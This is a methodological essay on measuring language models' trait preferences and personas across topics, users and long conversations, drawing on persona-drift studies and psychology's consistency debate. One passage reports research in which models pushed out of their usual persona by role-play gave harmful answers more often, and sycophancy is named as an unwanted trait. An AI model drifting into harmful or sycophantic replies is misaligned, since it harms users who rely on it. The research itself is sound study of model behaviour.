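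A shorter list of traits would require fewer trials. With 30 traits, about 5,200 trials per topic would give each trait as many appearances as it had in the original test, so testing five topics would take only slightly more trials than that test did. The list should leave out most near-synonyms, which add little here, and keep traits that plausibly depend on the topic.

Comparing whole rankings requires the same correction for noise as before. With 5,000 trials per topic and a true spread of 100 points, each ranking has a reliability of about 0.85. A correlation of 0.83 between the rankings for code and fiction would therefore show no sign of a topic effect. A correlation of 0.50 would rise only to 0.59 after the correction, which would clearly show that the topic matters.

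Researchers who also want one overall ranking can weight the topics and publish the weights. They should average the win rates and not the Elo scores, because the two give different answers. With equal weights, methodical's win rates against playful of 90% on code and 30% on fiction average 60%, which is a lead of 70 Elo points. Averaging its Elo lead of 382 points on code and its deficit of 147 on fiction gives a lead of 117. If the researchers also publish the results for each topic, anyone can recalculate the ranking for another mix, such as that of a coding assistant whose users rarely ask for stories.

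Anyone could take a first look without collecting new replies, by labeling the user messages in the data that Krishna and colleagues released and computing rankings by topic. A single model's 10,256 trials would be too few for most topics, but pooling all 102,560 replies would help. If a tenth of the messages were about code, the pooled data would contain about as many coding trials as one model's entire test. Pooled rankings could show how topic affects the models' choices on average, but not whether Claude and Grok respond to it differently.

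## Changing the user and the conversation so far

In a trait-choice test, the model is told to express its chosen trait throughout the conversation, but the judge normally reads only the first reply. A trait ranking therefore describes how a model opens conversations. It can't show whether a model that starts out patient is still patient ten messages later, or whether it would have answered the same question bluntly for another user.

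### How earlier turns affect the next reply

A language model carries nothing from one reply to the next except the text of the conversation, and the instruction forbids it to name the trait it chose. If a model would pick patient over blunt 60% of the time, chance decides which trait it shows in a given conversation. When the user writes again, the model can infer its earlier choice only from the wording of its first reply. If that reply was a two-line answer that could be read as either patient or blunt, the model effectively chooses again between the same two options. Its hidden reasoning may have named the trait, but this helps only if the software keeps that reasoning in the conversation.

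Models also tend to continue the text they see. In the text they learn from, a speaker who jokes in one paragraph usually jokes in the next, so one playful reply makes another more likely. A model may also match the user's tone or act on what it infers the user wants, and these can conflict. If someone writes "lol my code is on fire again, just give me the fix", matching the tone favors a playful reply, but giving the user what they want favors a concise one.

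### Users who draw a model out of its usual persona

No published trait rankings appear to be broken down by type of user. The closest evidence comes from models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded these while Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B played 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They subtracted the average activations during role-play from the average when the model behaved normally. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

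They then had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic, and the conversations ran for up to 15 turns. When users wanted help with code or writing, the tested models stayed near their usual persona. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far from it. This happened with all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

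The kind of message also mattered within conversations. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the models close to their usual persona. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away from it.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and again found a main direction that separated assistant-like traits from the rest. Methodical, calm and conscientious were at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other. So models might well choose a trait such as methodical less often in a trait-choice test when the user is upset. This is only a guess, because the analysis measured activations rather than choices, and the models in these conversations were not instructed to adopt a trait.

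These results also don't separate the effect of the user from that of the subject, because upset people tend to ask about different things. To isolate the user's effect, researchers could rewrite a single request in several ways, keeping the trait pair and its order the same. They should vary identity and tone separately, because a nurse and an engineer can both be curt or friendly. Suppose patient beats blunt 80% of the time when the user sounds worried and 45% when the user sounds hurried. Patient would then lead by 241 Elo points with the worried user and trail by 35 with the hurried one. The coin-toss control, which assigns the trait at random, would show how much of this difference comes from the judge or from the model's ordinary response to a worried user.

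### Drift or a response to the latest message

A model whose persona changes during a conversation may be drifting, or it may be responding to changes in the user's messages. Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two. They converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning, then used these to predict the position of the next reply on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

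The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. If replies depended only on the latest message, and successive messages were unrelated, the message would explain about half as much of the movement as of the position. It explained only 10% of the movement, well below that level, probably because successive messages in a conversation resemble each other, which also makes it hard to rule out an effect of history. For example, a late message in a therapy-like conversation may predict an unusual position partly because it follows a long emotional exchange. Sending the same message after different histories would be a better test.

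Another of their experiments comes closer to this. They had models play a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the model's usual persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the role came from a system prompt, which normally stays in force for the whole conversation, so the prompt could have influenced the second reply directly rather than through the first.

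### Assigned personas over longer conversations

A model can drift from the persona in its system prompt as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other. Llama 2 70B and other models drifted significantly within eight rounds. The researchers attribute this partly to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. As the conversation grows, the system prompt receives a smaller share of the attention.

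*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models gradually lost the knowledge, style and consistency of their assigned persona, and lost them faster in dialogues with a practical goal than in dialogues about the persona itself.

Repeating the instruction slows the decline but doesn't stop it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares reminders in simulated conversations. Without any reminder, the persona score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Restating the full persona three times left the score at 13.2, and three shorter prompts to reflect on the persona left it at 10.9. Each figure is an average over 200 conversations. Sending reminders only when the score had dropped too far worked about as well as sending them on a fixed schedule.

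Most of these personas probably involved more than a single trait does, so the decline may differ in size for trait choices, but its direction could be the same. A model that usually writes methodically has little trouble staying methodical, but it may lose a poetic voice after a few exchanges. A ranking based on the tenth reply would then lean further toward the model's usual style than one based on the first, even if the model's initial choices were the same.

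### Situations described in the prompt

Researchers can also change the context without a long conversation by describing a situation in the prompt. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *PTCBench* with a Big Five questionnaire. They used six places, such as a bar, a campus and a vehicle, and six life events, such as marriage, divorce and job loss. They tested four models and two agent programs, AutoGen and CAMEL, both using GPT-4o-mini.

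The table shows the intraclass correlations for five of the six systems, both for a single run and for the average of several runs.

| System | No situation, single run | No situation, average | With situation, single run | With situation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
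| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Every system became less consistent, but the reliability figures for averaged runs exaggerate the decline for some systems. By the Spearman-Brown formula, GPT-4o-mini's 0.91 at baseline is about what averaging five runs would give, while its 0.85 with a situation is about what averaging three would give. With five runs in both conditions, its reliability would have fallen only from 0.91 to 0.90. Gemini's single-run reliability fell substantially, from 0.96 to 0.86.

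These figures are probably too high, because Yu and colleagues accepted a result only if the reliability of the average was above 0.8 and otherwise reran the assessment. Discarding the least consistent results makes the rest look steadier, and it may have hidden some of the situations' effect.

The intraclass correlations also don't show how far a situation moved the scores. A model that answered "strongly agree" to everything about anxiety after a divorce, in run after run, would count as perfectly reliable even if the divorce had completely changed its answers. The paper contradicts itself about how far the scores moved. According to the text, Gemini's openness and extraversion rose by up to 10 points in places such as a campus or a vehicle, but a detailed table lists slight declines in both traits for both places.

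Another problem is that the comparison with the plain questionnaire measures the effect of the situation together with the effects of other changes to the prompt. The version with a situation told the model to immerse itself in the situation and suggested that its answers might change, which invites different answers. It also showed the model its earlier trait scores and some of its earlier answers, which gives it something to stay close to. A control could use the same long prompt with an uneventful situation, such as an ordinary afternoon at home.

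*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It gave eight models 100 personas and had them answer a Big Five questionnaire before and after 11 life events. It also repeated the questionnaire without any event. Without an event, scores changed by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points, depending on the model. After an event and a chance to reflect on it, they changed by 0.100 to 0.237 points, which was 1.6 to nine times the change in the same model's control. For the model with the smallest ratio, most of the apparent effect of an event could be ordinary variation between runs.

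The changes also seemed to persist after the conversation moved to another subject. After some unrelated dialogue, the study remeasured the scores that had moved by more than a threshold. In Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 3, the two models where changes persisted most, 85.3% of these changes were still in the same direction. However, the initial and later changes are both measured from the same score before the event, so an error in that score pushes both in the same direction. Even changes that were pure noise would keep their direction more than two thirds of the time.

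### Keeping earlier answers in view

Many questionnaire studies start a new conversation for every question. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared this with asking all the questions in one conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers. They gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire three times under each condition and counted the items that received the same score in all three runs. In some tests, they changed the order of the answer options or the wording of the instruction between runs. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for separate conversations and the second is for a single conversation.

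| Model | Nothing changed | Answer options reordered | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% → 93% | 45% → 91% | 53% → 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% → 100% | 37% → 41% | 46% → 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% → 100% | 8% → 26% | 39% → 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 100% | 33% → 36% | 13% → 77% |

Keeping earlier answers in the context usually made the models more consistent, but not GPT-4 Turbo or the small Llama when their instructions were reworded. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the improvement to in-context learning, in which the earlier answers serve as examples for the next one. As they included more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recent answers, its responses gradually approached those it gave with the full history.

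Sandhan and colleagues also falsified the history by replacing every earlier answer with the neutral option before asking the next question. Without this change, the models chose that option only two or three times in 120 items. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose the neutral option 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely, so the answers of those last two models reflected only the visible pattern. All these models are now old, and newer ones might resist false answers better.

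Higher agreement between runs doesn't necessarily mean that a questionnaire measures personality better. Both GPT models became more consistent on plain reruns when they could see their earlier answers, but their personality profiles also changed more than those of the other models in the comparison. Sandhan and colleagues argue that the new profiles may be more accurate. They had both models play 32 fictional characters and compared the scores with human ratings of the same characters. The average error fell from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo. These gains are small, given that random answers had an error of 8.21, and they were measured only on characters the models were told to play.

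In a trait-choice test, this kind of self-imitation would make a model's preference look more stable over a conversation than it is. A model that picked "patient" by a narrow margin could stay patient for 20 replies because it kept imitating its earlier ones.

### Questionnaires and replies can disagree

Giving a model a questionnaire late in a conversation would be a quick way to check its persona, but the largest audit of this kind suggests that the answers would be a poor substitute for reading the replies. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026) presents this audit of AI companions, called ANCHOR, which uses 2,008 simulated conversations and covers four models, 27 personas, nine schedules of interaction and three kinds of generated memory. One part combines a 102-item questionnaire with judgments of individual turns, and another consists of questions about the events of the conversations.

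The stability of the questionnaire answers varied by model and by aspect of the persona. The answers also disagreed with how evaluators judged the replies, and the results depended on the evaluator. No combination of model and settings reliably preserved the persona.

One explanation for the disagreement is that a model can answer a question about its persona by looking up the description in its prompt, even when its replies have slipped back into its usual style. The reverse could also happen if the model keeps imitating its earlier replies but interprets an abstract question in a new way. A multi-turn trait-choice test should therefore score the replies and leave out questions such as "Are you still being patient?", which would also remind the model of its task.

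Wu also tested whether the models kept track of the shared history, and they averaged only 44.4% accuracy. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than guessing among four options. A model that has lost track of how the user feels cannot adapt its manner accordingly, so some changes in manner over a long conversation may come from poor recall rather than a changed preference.

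### A trained model continues an untrained model's reply

Maiya and colleagues' two-turn test comes closest to separating the effect of a model's character from the effect of the earlier conversation. In each conversation, the original model, before any character training, answered one of 500 prompts. A trained version then took over and received the message "Tell me more". Its character conflicted with the ordinary assistant's reply, which now looked like its own.

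A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognize the 11 personas, then predicted which persona had written the second reply. The table gives its F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines the share of each persona's replies it identified with the share of its predictions for that persona that were correct.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a model that acts out the persona | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
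| The same, plus introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

In the introspection stage, the models trained on texts they had written about their own character and on conversations with themselves. Those conversations ran for ten turns, which may have taught the models to maintain a persona. The paper doesn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the written self-descriptions, so it's unclear which helped.

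The scores show that the effect of the full training usually persists after one reply in another style. The paper gives no score for the same follow-up after a first reply in character, so we can't tell how much the other style weakened the effect. The ordinary reply lowered Qwen's score considerably if it would otherwise have been 0.99, but almost not at all if it would have been only 0.88. The personas, such as sarcastic or poetic, were also deliberately strong. A mild preference for patient over blunt could be much easier to override.

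### A multi-turn trait-choice test

A trait-choice test could use the same method, starting with the usual instruction and a pair of traits, then continuing for five replies. Short follow-ups such as "Can you give me an example?" fit almost any reply and keep the conversations comparable. A simulated user would be more realistic, but it would react to the model's tone, so a small difference in the first reply could grow with every turn.

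The judge should read replies 1, 2 and 5. Reply 2 shows whether the choice carries over past the first reply, and reply 5 shows whether it lasts. The judge should see each reply on its own, in random order and without its number, because calling one reply patient may make the judge more likely to call the next one patient too.

Comparing only the win rates at the first and fifth replies would not be enough. Suppose patient beats blunt in 70% of first replies. The table shows three possible results at the fifth reply.

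| What the model does | Patient at reply 5 after a patient start | Patient at reply 5 after a blunt start | Patient at reply 5 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly keeps its first choice | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Chooses again for each reply | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Slides toward a patient usual style | 97% | 60% | 86% |

The overall rates in the first two rows are almost the same, so the trait ranking would hardly change in either case. But one model keeps following the instruction, while the other stops after the first reply. To show this difference, researchers need to report the fifth reply separately for each starting trait.

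Even then, the first choice may not be the reason the first and fifth replies match. A worried user's messages might lead the model to choose "patient" every time. To test this, researchers could keep the user's messages and replace the model's earlier replies with ones that show the other trait. If the fifth reply changes too, the model is following its own earlier text. If it stays patient, the user's messages or the model's preference matter more. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the fifth reply is patient, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about 400 conversations with each version of the earlier replies.

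Drift can also resemble a fresh choice, since both can turn a blunt first reply into a patient fifth one. Adding conversations in which the instruction assigns the trait helps distinguish them. If the model is told to be blunt and the judge recognizes bluntness in 90% of first replies but only 60% of fifth replies, the trait is fading or the later messages leave less room to show it. If bluntness stays at 90% when assigned but falls to 60% when chosen, the model is probably making a new choice.

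The extra replies in a conversation add less information about the model's overall preferences than the same number of independent replies would. If *m* replies in a conversation correlate at *c* with one another, they give about as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*c*) independent replies. At a correlation of 0.6, five replies are equivalent to about 1.5. The noise correction for two rankings also fails here, because replies 1 and 5 share a trait pair and a user, so their errors are not independent. Comparing the ranking from the first replies of one set of conversations with the ranking from the fifth replies of another set avoids this problem.

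The shorter list of 30 traits takes about 5,200 trials, so five replies per conversation would come to about 26,000 replies, about as many as in the original test. The replaced histories and assigned traits would add to this, but they need only a few pairs, preferably ones where the model has a clear but not overwhelming favorite.

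## Whether variation across contexts is noise or character

A model that chooses methodical for code and playful for fiction produces two different trait rankings. Researchers could average the two and count the difference as error, or they could treat the difference as part of the model's character, as people do with a friend who is loud at parties and quiet at work. Psychologists argued over this choice for decades, and much but not all of their reasoning applies to language models.

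### The debate about people

Psychologists usually study consistency by ranking a group of people by how strongly they show one trait in one situation, ranking them again in another, and correlating the two rankings. Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* reviewed decades of such studies and found low correlations, seldom much above 0.3. Some readers concluded that broad traits such as friendliness or honesty hardly exist.

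Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that behavior on a single occasion is too noisy to judge by, and that averages over many occasions are much more consistent. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, if behavior in single situations correlates at only 0.2, averages over 20 situations correlate at 0.83. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept this result but object that averaging treats all variation between situations as error. They compare it to studying only the climate, which can show that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles but can't explain why the weather changes from day to day.

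William Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of behavior. He had people report how they were acting several times a day, and found that a typical person's behavior varied widely, but its average and spread stayed much the same over time. For a model, this would mean reporting how much the win rate for "playful" varies across contexts, as well as its average. But a distribution doesn't show which contexts produce which behavior, so a model that is playful in fiction and methodical in code could have the same distribution as one that does the reverse.

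Mischel and Shoda keep this information. They describe a study of children aged 7 to 13 at a six-week summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then measured each child's behavior relative to the average for all the children in that situation. This removed any pattern the children shared, such as becoming more aggressive when teased.

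If the remaining variation were only noise, a child's profile from one set of occasions would not, on average, resemble the child's profile from another. Mischel and Shoda give two examples for verbal aggression. One child was far more aggressive than other children when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than them when another child approached him in a friendly way. His profiles from two separate sets of occasions correlated at 0.89, while a second child's correlated at 0.49.

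Neither example proves much alone, because each profile has only five points. Two unrelated profiles would correlate at 0.49 or more about one time in five, and at 0.89 or more about one time in fifty. From the whole group, Mischel and Shoda conclude that the children did have distinctive, stable profiles. They call these profiles "if ... then ..." patterns, and argue that they are as much a part of personality as average behavior.

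### What carries over to models

The low correlations found in people can't be compared directly with correlations between a model's trait rankings. Psychologists compared people on one trait, whereas a trait ranking compares the traits of one model. Traits that a model avoids on every topic, such as "foolish", keep the correlation between its rankings high, so a correlation of 0.65 between code and fiction would not show that models are more consistent than people. It would be fairer to rank several models by how often they choose "playful" for code and compare that with their ranking for fiction.

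The camp study's method of subtracting the group average can be used with language models. If every model is methodical in code, that pattern reflects how models handle code and does little to distinguish Claude. To find what is distinctive about Claude, researchers would need to subtract the average context profile of several models from Claude's.

Stability over time is weaker evidence of character in a model than in a child. When a child reacts badly to warnings for six weeks, something lasting in the child probably causes it. A model's weights don't change between trials, so any regular effect of the prompt on its choices will repeat, including effects that nobody would call character. But researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times without it remembering earlier trials, so they can measure noise much more precisely than they could with children.

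The choice of situations matters for both. Mischel and Shoda avoided defining situations by place or activity, because a finding about woodworking lessons might not hold elsewhere. They asked children and staff to describe individual campers and collected the qualifiers in those descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they identified two features that mattered: whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child.

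A model's choices may depend on features that topic labels like "code" and "fiction" don't capture, such as whether the task has a checkable answer or whether the user seems upset. Researchers could look for these features by asking frequent users to describe a model and collecting qualifiers such as "when I paste in an error message".

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, extends the idea of reliability to several sources of variation at once. For one model, a trait's score in one run of the test in one context is

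score = overall average + trait effect + trait-by-context effect + residual

The trait effect is how far the trait is above or below the average over all contexts. The trait-by-context effect is how much better or worse the trait does in a given context than usual. The residual is the variation from run to run.

Most tests would also need a term for the context, since people might score higher on every kind of sociability at a party. A trait-choice test doesn't need one because forced choices are zero-sum. The average score is the same in every context, so context can only change the traits' scores relative to one another.

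Context can widen or narrow all the gaps between trait scores, for example if the judge detects traits more easily in long replies. This would count as a trait-by-context effect even if no trait changed rank. Researchers who care only about the order should first put the scores from all contexts on the same scale.

A model might have a trait variance of 6,400, a trait-by-context variance of 2,500 and a residual variance of 900, which are standard deviations of 80, 50 and 30 Elo points. The total variance of a single run would then be 9,800.

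| Comparison | Calculation | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs in the same context | (6,400 + 2,500) / 9,800 | 0.91 |
| Single runs in two different contexts | 6,400 / 9,800 | 0.65 |
| Context profiles from two sets of runs | 2,500 / (2,500 + 900) | 0.74 |
| Averages over two different sets of five contexts | 6,400 / (6,400 + 500 + 180) | 0.90 |

To calculate the context profiles, researchers subtract each trait's average over all contexts from its score in each one. This removes the trait effect and leaves only the 2,500 and the 900. Averaging over five contexts divides both by five, which gives the 500 and the 180 in the last row.

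The 0.91 shows that the test is not too noisy to use, though someone who saw only the 0.65 might conclude that it is. The 0.74 shows that most of the difference between contexts would reappear in a rerun. Someone who saw only the 0.90 would have a good general ranking but would not know that the model's choices depend on context.

Repeating the test in one context does not replace testing in several. An average of five runs on code would correlate at 0.98 with another such average, but at only 0.70 with an average of five runs on fiction, which is hardly better than a single run.

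Researchers can estimate all three variances from real data by running the test twice in each of several contexts. The covariance between a model's scores in different contexts estimates the trait variance. The covariance between two runs in the same context estimates the sum of the trait and trait-by-context variances, so subtracting the first covariance from the second gives the trait-by-context variance. The residual variance is the total variance minus these two. Two contexts are enough to calculate these estimates, but the results would depend heavily on which two the researchers picked.

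Finding a profile that distinguishes one model from others takes more data. Suppose a pattern shared by all models accounts for 2,000 of the 2,500, leaving 500 that is particular to this model. After researchers subtract the shared pattern, the model's profile would correlate with its rerun at only 500/1,400, or 0.36. Averaging four runs in each context would raise this to 0.69.

### One scale of preference with random error

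Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, explain a model's choices with a single scale of preference. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They assume that each outcome has a utility that varies randomly around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

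Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a model answers differently when the question is repeated or the options change places, the formula treats this as random variation.

Considerable evidence supports a common scale. The formula predicted choices more accurately for larger models, and the largest produced cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-rated option more than 60% of the time. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed similar across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, and even when the question followed a long software-engineering log.

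*LLMs Contain Multitudes* objects that the last test shows only whether irrelevant text affects preferences, since the log had nothing to do with the choice. A bug report gives a model no reason to choose differently between saving a child and saving a company's model weights. In a trait-choice test, by contrast, the context is the user's message, which the model has to answer.

A good fit also can't show that the variation is random. Suppose playful has a utility of 1 for fiction and −1 for code, while three rival traits have utilities of −1, 0 and 1 for both, and every trait has a variance of 0.25. If half the messages ask for fiction and half for code, playful wins 75%, 50% and 25% of its matches against the three rivals. A formula that ignores the topic reproduces all three figures if it gives playful an average utility of 0 and a variance of about 2. The fit would be perfect, even though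 the added variance comes from a regular response to the topic.

The low rate of cycles has the same limitation. A model could rank traits differently for code and for fiction without a cycle in either ranking, and a test within either context would show no inconsistency.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally that we can infer little from coherence alone about which goals an AI system will pursue, and that many decision theorists don't consider it irrational to leave some options unranked. A model with no preference between mystical and tactical would therefore not be defective, though a forced-choice test will still record one as preferred.

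### Stable dispositions to choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* defines preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, and takes no position on whether models feel anything. This definition allows preferences to depend on context, because dispositions usually show only under certain conditions. Glass is fragile even though it breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, a model could have a stable disposition to be methodical when it writes code.

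One of the paper's main findings is that most models' choice of task length depended on the kind of task. The researchers offered 20 models a choice between a task and a version twice as long, then had them do the one they picked. At the same length, most models were more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task, such as converting temperatures, than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors. Because the models had to do the work, these choices are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical question.

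However, the choices all came in much the same format, so they don't show whether the preferences would hold if the surrounding task changed. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the setting matters a lot. When the models could write about anything they liked, a judge model labeled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". When the models had free time with a command line and web access, they did very different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

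Someone who inferred from the essays that all these models are contemplative would have predicted the second experiment badly. The models may still have stable dispositions that depend on context, being contemplative when they write and exploratory when they have tools. But adding conditions after seeing the results could explain any results, so this explanation is testable only if researchers specify the conditions in advance and check them on new cases.

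### Preferences that exist only within a context

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* goes further and describes a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". On this view, a preference is well defined only in the context where researchers measured it, so it is a mistake to ask what the model prefers in general.

The best evidence for this view is that the effects of context are regular. All five models leaned further toward the Global South in the vlog script, which random error would not have caused. The strength of the preferences also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. This ratio is weaker evidence than the regular shifts, because it compares the highest and lowest of five estimates and noise alone would push it above 1.

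Still, the overall order of the outcomes barely changed between tasks, so the models' preferences have a large part that is common across tasks and a part that depends on context. Claiming that preferences exist only within a context is like treating the 2,500 in the variance example as the whole 8,900.

There is no natural place to stop dividing contexts. Coding includes debugging, which includes debugging for a tired user at midnight. A preference that held only in the narrowest context would cover a single message, so nobody could distinguish it from a single choice. A context is useful only if it is broad enough that a model's choices on some messages predict its choices on others.

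Because the models shifted in the same direction, the shifts are also weaker evidence about any one model's character. The five models came from four developers and probably learned similar conventions about vlogs from similar text. Subtracting the average profile, as in the camp study, would remove this shared pattern.

### Role-play and guesses about the user

A model that changes its manner may only be supplying what the situation calls for. This is especially plausible in a trait-choice test, because the model is instructed to play a part. A request for a bedtime story also strongly suggests that the user would welcome a playful reply. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites an Anthropic system card (a report that accompanies a new model) in which Claude's preferences shifted substantially depending on who was asking and how.

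One could answer that guessing what people want is part of character. We call a host tactful because she notices what her guests need and adapts to it. If Claude and Grok responded differently to the same hints, users would see that as a difference in personality, whatever its cause.

The explanations nevertheless predict different results when users state their wishes. Researchers could add a line such as "I'd enjoy some humor" or "Any style is fine" to a coding request. If the line about humor cuts methodical's win rate over playful from 90% to 45%, the original preference was probably a guess about what the user wanted. If the rate falls only to 85%, the model is methodical about code even when the user would like something else.

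Researchers could also ask the model which of two traits each user would prefer, then build a context profile from these predictions. If this profile and the one built from the model's own choices each have a rerun correlation of 0.74, they should correlate with each other at no more than about 0.74. A correlation of 0.70 would mean that the model's choices and its predictions are nearly the same. This evidence is weaker than the effect of a stated wish, because the model might assume that users share its own preferences.

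Developers want some of this variation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company is aiming for, calls for the model to adapt its tone and style to the setting while keeping its underlying values and personality constant. An honest model might tell a grieving person a hard truth gently and tell a programmer bluntly that the code won't work. It would be equally honest in both conversations, but a trait-choice test could record "gentle" in one and "blunt" in the other.

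By this standard, a large trait-by-context variance is good for some traits and bad for others. A developer would be happy for a model to be concise in one context and poetic in another, but not for it to be sycophantic whenever the user seems important. A single correlation over all 144 traits mixes these cases. Researchers could calculate the variance separately for style traits and for traits that developers don't want in any context.

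### What a repeatable profile still has to show

A context profile that disappears in a rerun is noise, but one that reappears could still be an artifact, because order bias and the judge's biases also repeat. A judge that treats numbered steps as a sign of "methodical" could produce a profile with a rerun correlation of 0.74 even if the model had no trait preferences. The coin-toss control would reveal such an artifact.

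A real profile should also stay similar when the prompt describes the same context in different words. For example, researchers could replace "You are writing a reddit post" with "Your text will appear on a discussion forum". The profiles from the two versions should correlate almost as well as two runs of the same version. If the rerun correlation is 0.74 and the correlation between versions is 0.30, the profile mostly reflects the wording. Light rewording had a small effect in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which is encouraging.

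The profile should also hold for new topics within the same kind of task. Suppose the trait-by-context variance of 2,500 consists of 1,600 for the kind of task and 900 for the particular topic. A profile based on debugging Python would still correlate at 0.74 with its own rerun, but at only 1,600/3,400, or 0.47, with a profile based on fixing spreadsheet formulas. If researchers averaged over four topics of each kind, profiles from two separate sets of topics would correlate at 0.78. Rerunning the same messages could not show whether they had measured a response to coding in general or to Python in particular.

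The most useful test of a profile is whether it predicts the model's behavior when nobody has asked it to choose a trait. If a model picks "methodical" for code and "playful" for fiction, human raters should notice the same difference in its ordinary replies. Agreement would show that the profile describes something users encounter, but not whether the model writes this way from preference or habit.

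Evidence from other kinds of preference is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance by using their preferences as incentives, and found no reliable effect. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites research that links measured preferences to the advice models give and the requests they refuse. Preferences from pairwise choices may therefore predict some behavior but not all of it. Nobody seems to have tested, context by context, whether a trait ranking predicts behavior.

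### Models and persona prompts in EigenBench

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that differences between models persist when their instructions change. Language models compared one another's replies against a written description of a value, such as kindness. The models that wrote the replies didn't know the criterion. This is a comparison between models on one quality, as in the psychologists' studies, not a choice between traits.

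In one experiment, researchers gave each of five models five persona prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations for kindness. They attributed 79% of the variance to the persona and 21% to the model, and concluded that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

The appendix shows that the 79% is all the variation within each model. It includes the effect a persona has on every model, any unusual responses by particular models to particular personas, and noise. The 21% is the variation between the models' average scores, and some of it could be chance. If the 25 scores were random numbers, differences between the five models' averages would still account for about 17% of the variance.

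How much the 21% means depends on how the other 79% divides. If 60% comes from effects that the personas have on all the models, only 19% remains for noise and unusual responses. The correlation between the models' kindness scores under one persona and their scores under another would then be about 0.41. If only 20% comes from such shared effects, the correlation would be about 0.08, and a model's kindness under one persona would be almost no help in predicting its kindness under another. Calculating the average score for each persona would show which case is closer. Separating unusual responses from noise would also require a second run.

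Chang and colleagues also tested kindness with three sets of messages: questions from a Reddit forum, messages that volunteers wrote to a chatbot, and moral dilemmas about AI. They describe the scores as relatively consistent. The rankings of the five models correlate at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 between pairs of sets, but with so few models, a couple of swaps in rank can make that much difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first every time, while Grok 4 rose from fourth on the Reddit questions to second on the volunteers' messages, a gain of 91 Elo points.

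The wording of the criterion seems to matter less than the messages. When five models each wrote a description of conservatism, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the five descriptions. Across the three sets of messages, the standard deviation for kindness reached 47 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments concern different values. But it fits the pattern in pairwise choices, where the task also mattered more than light rewording.

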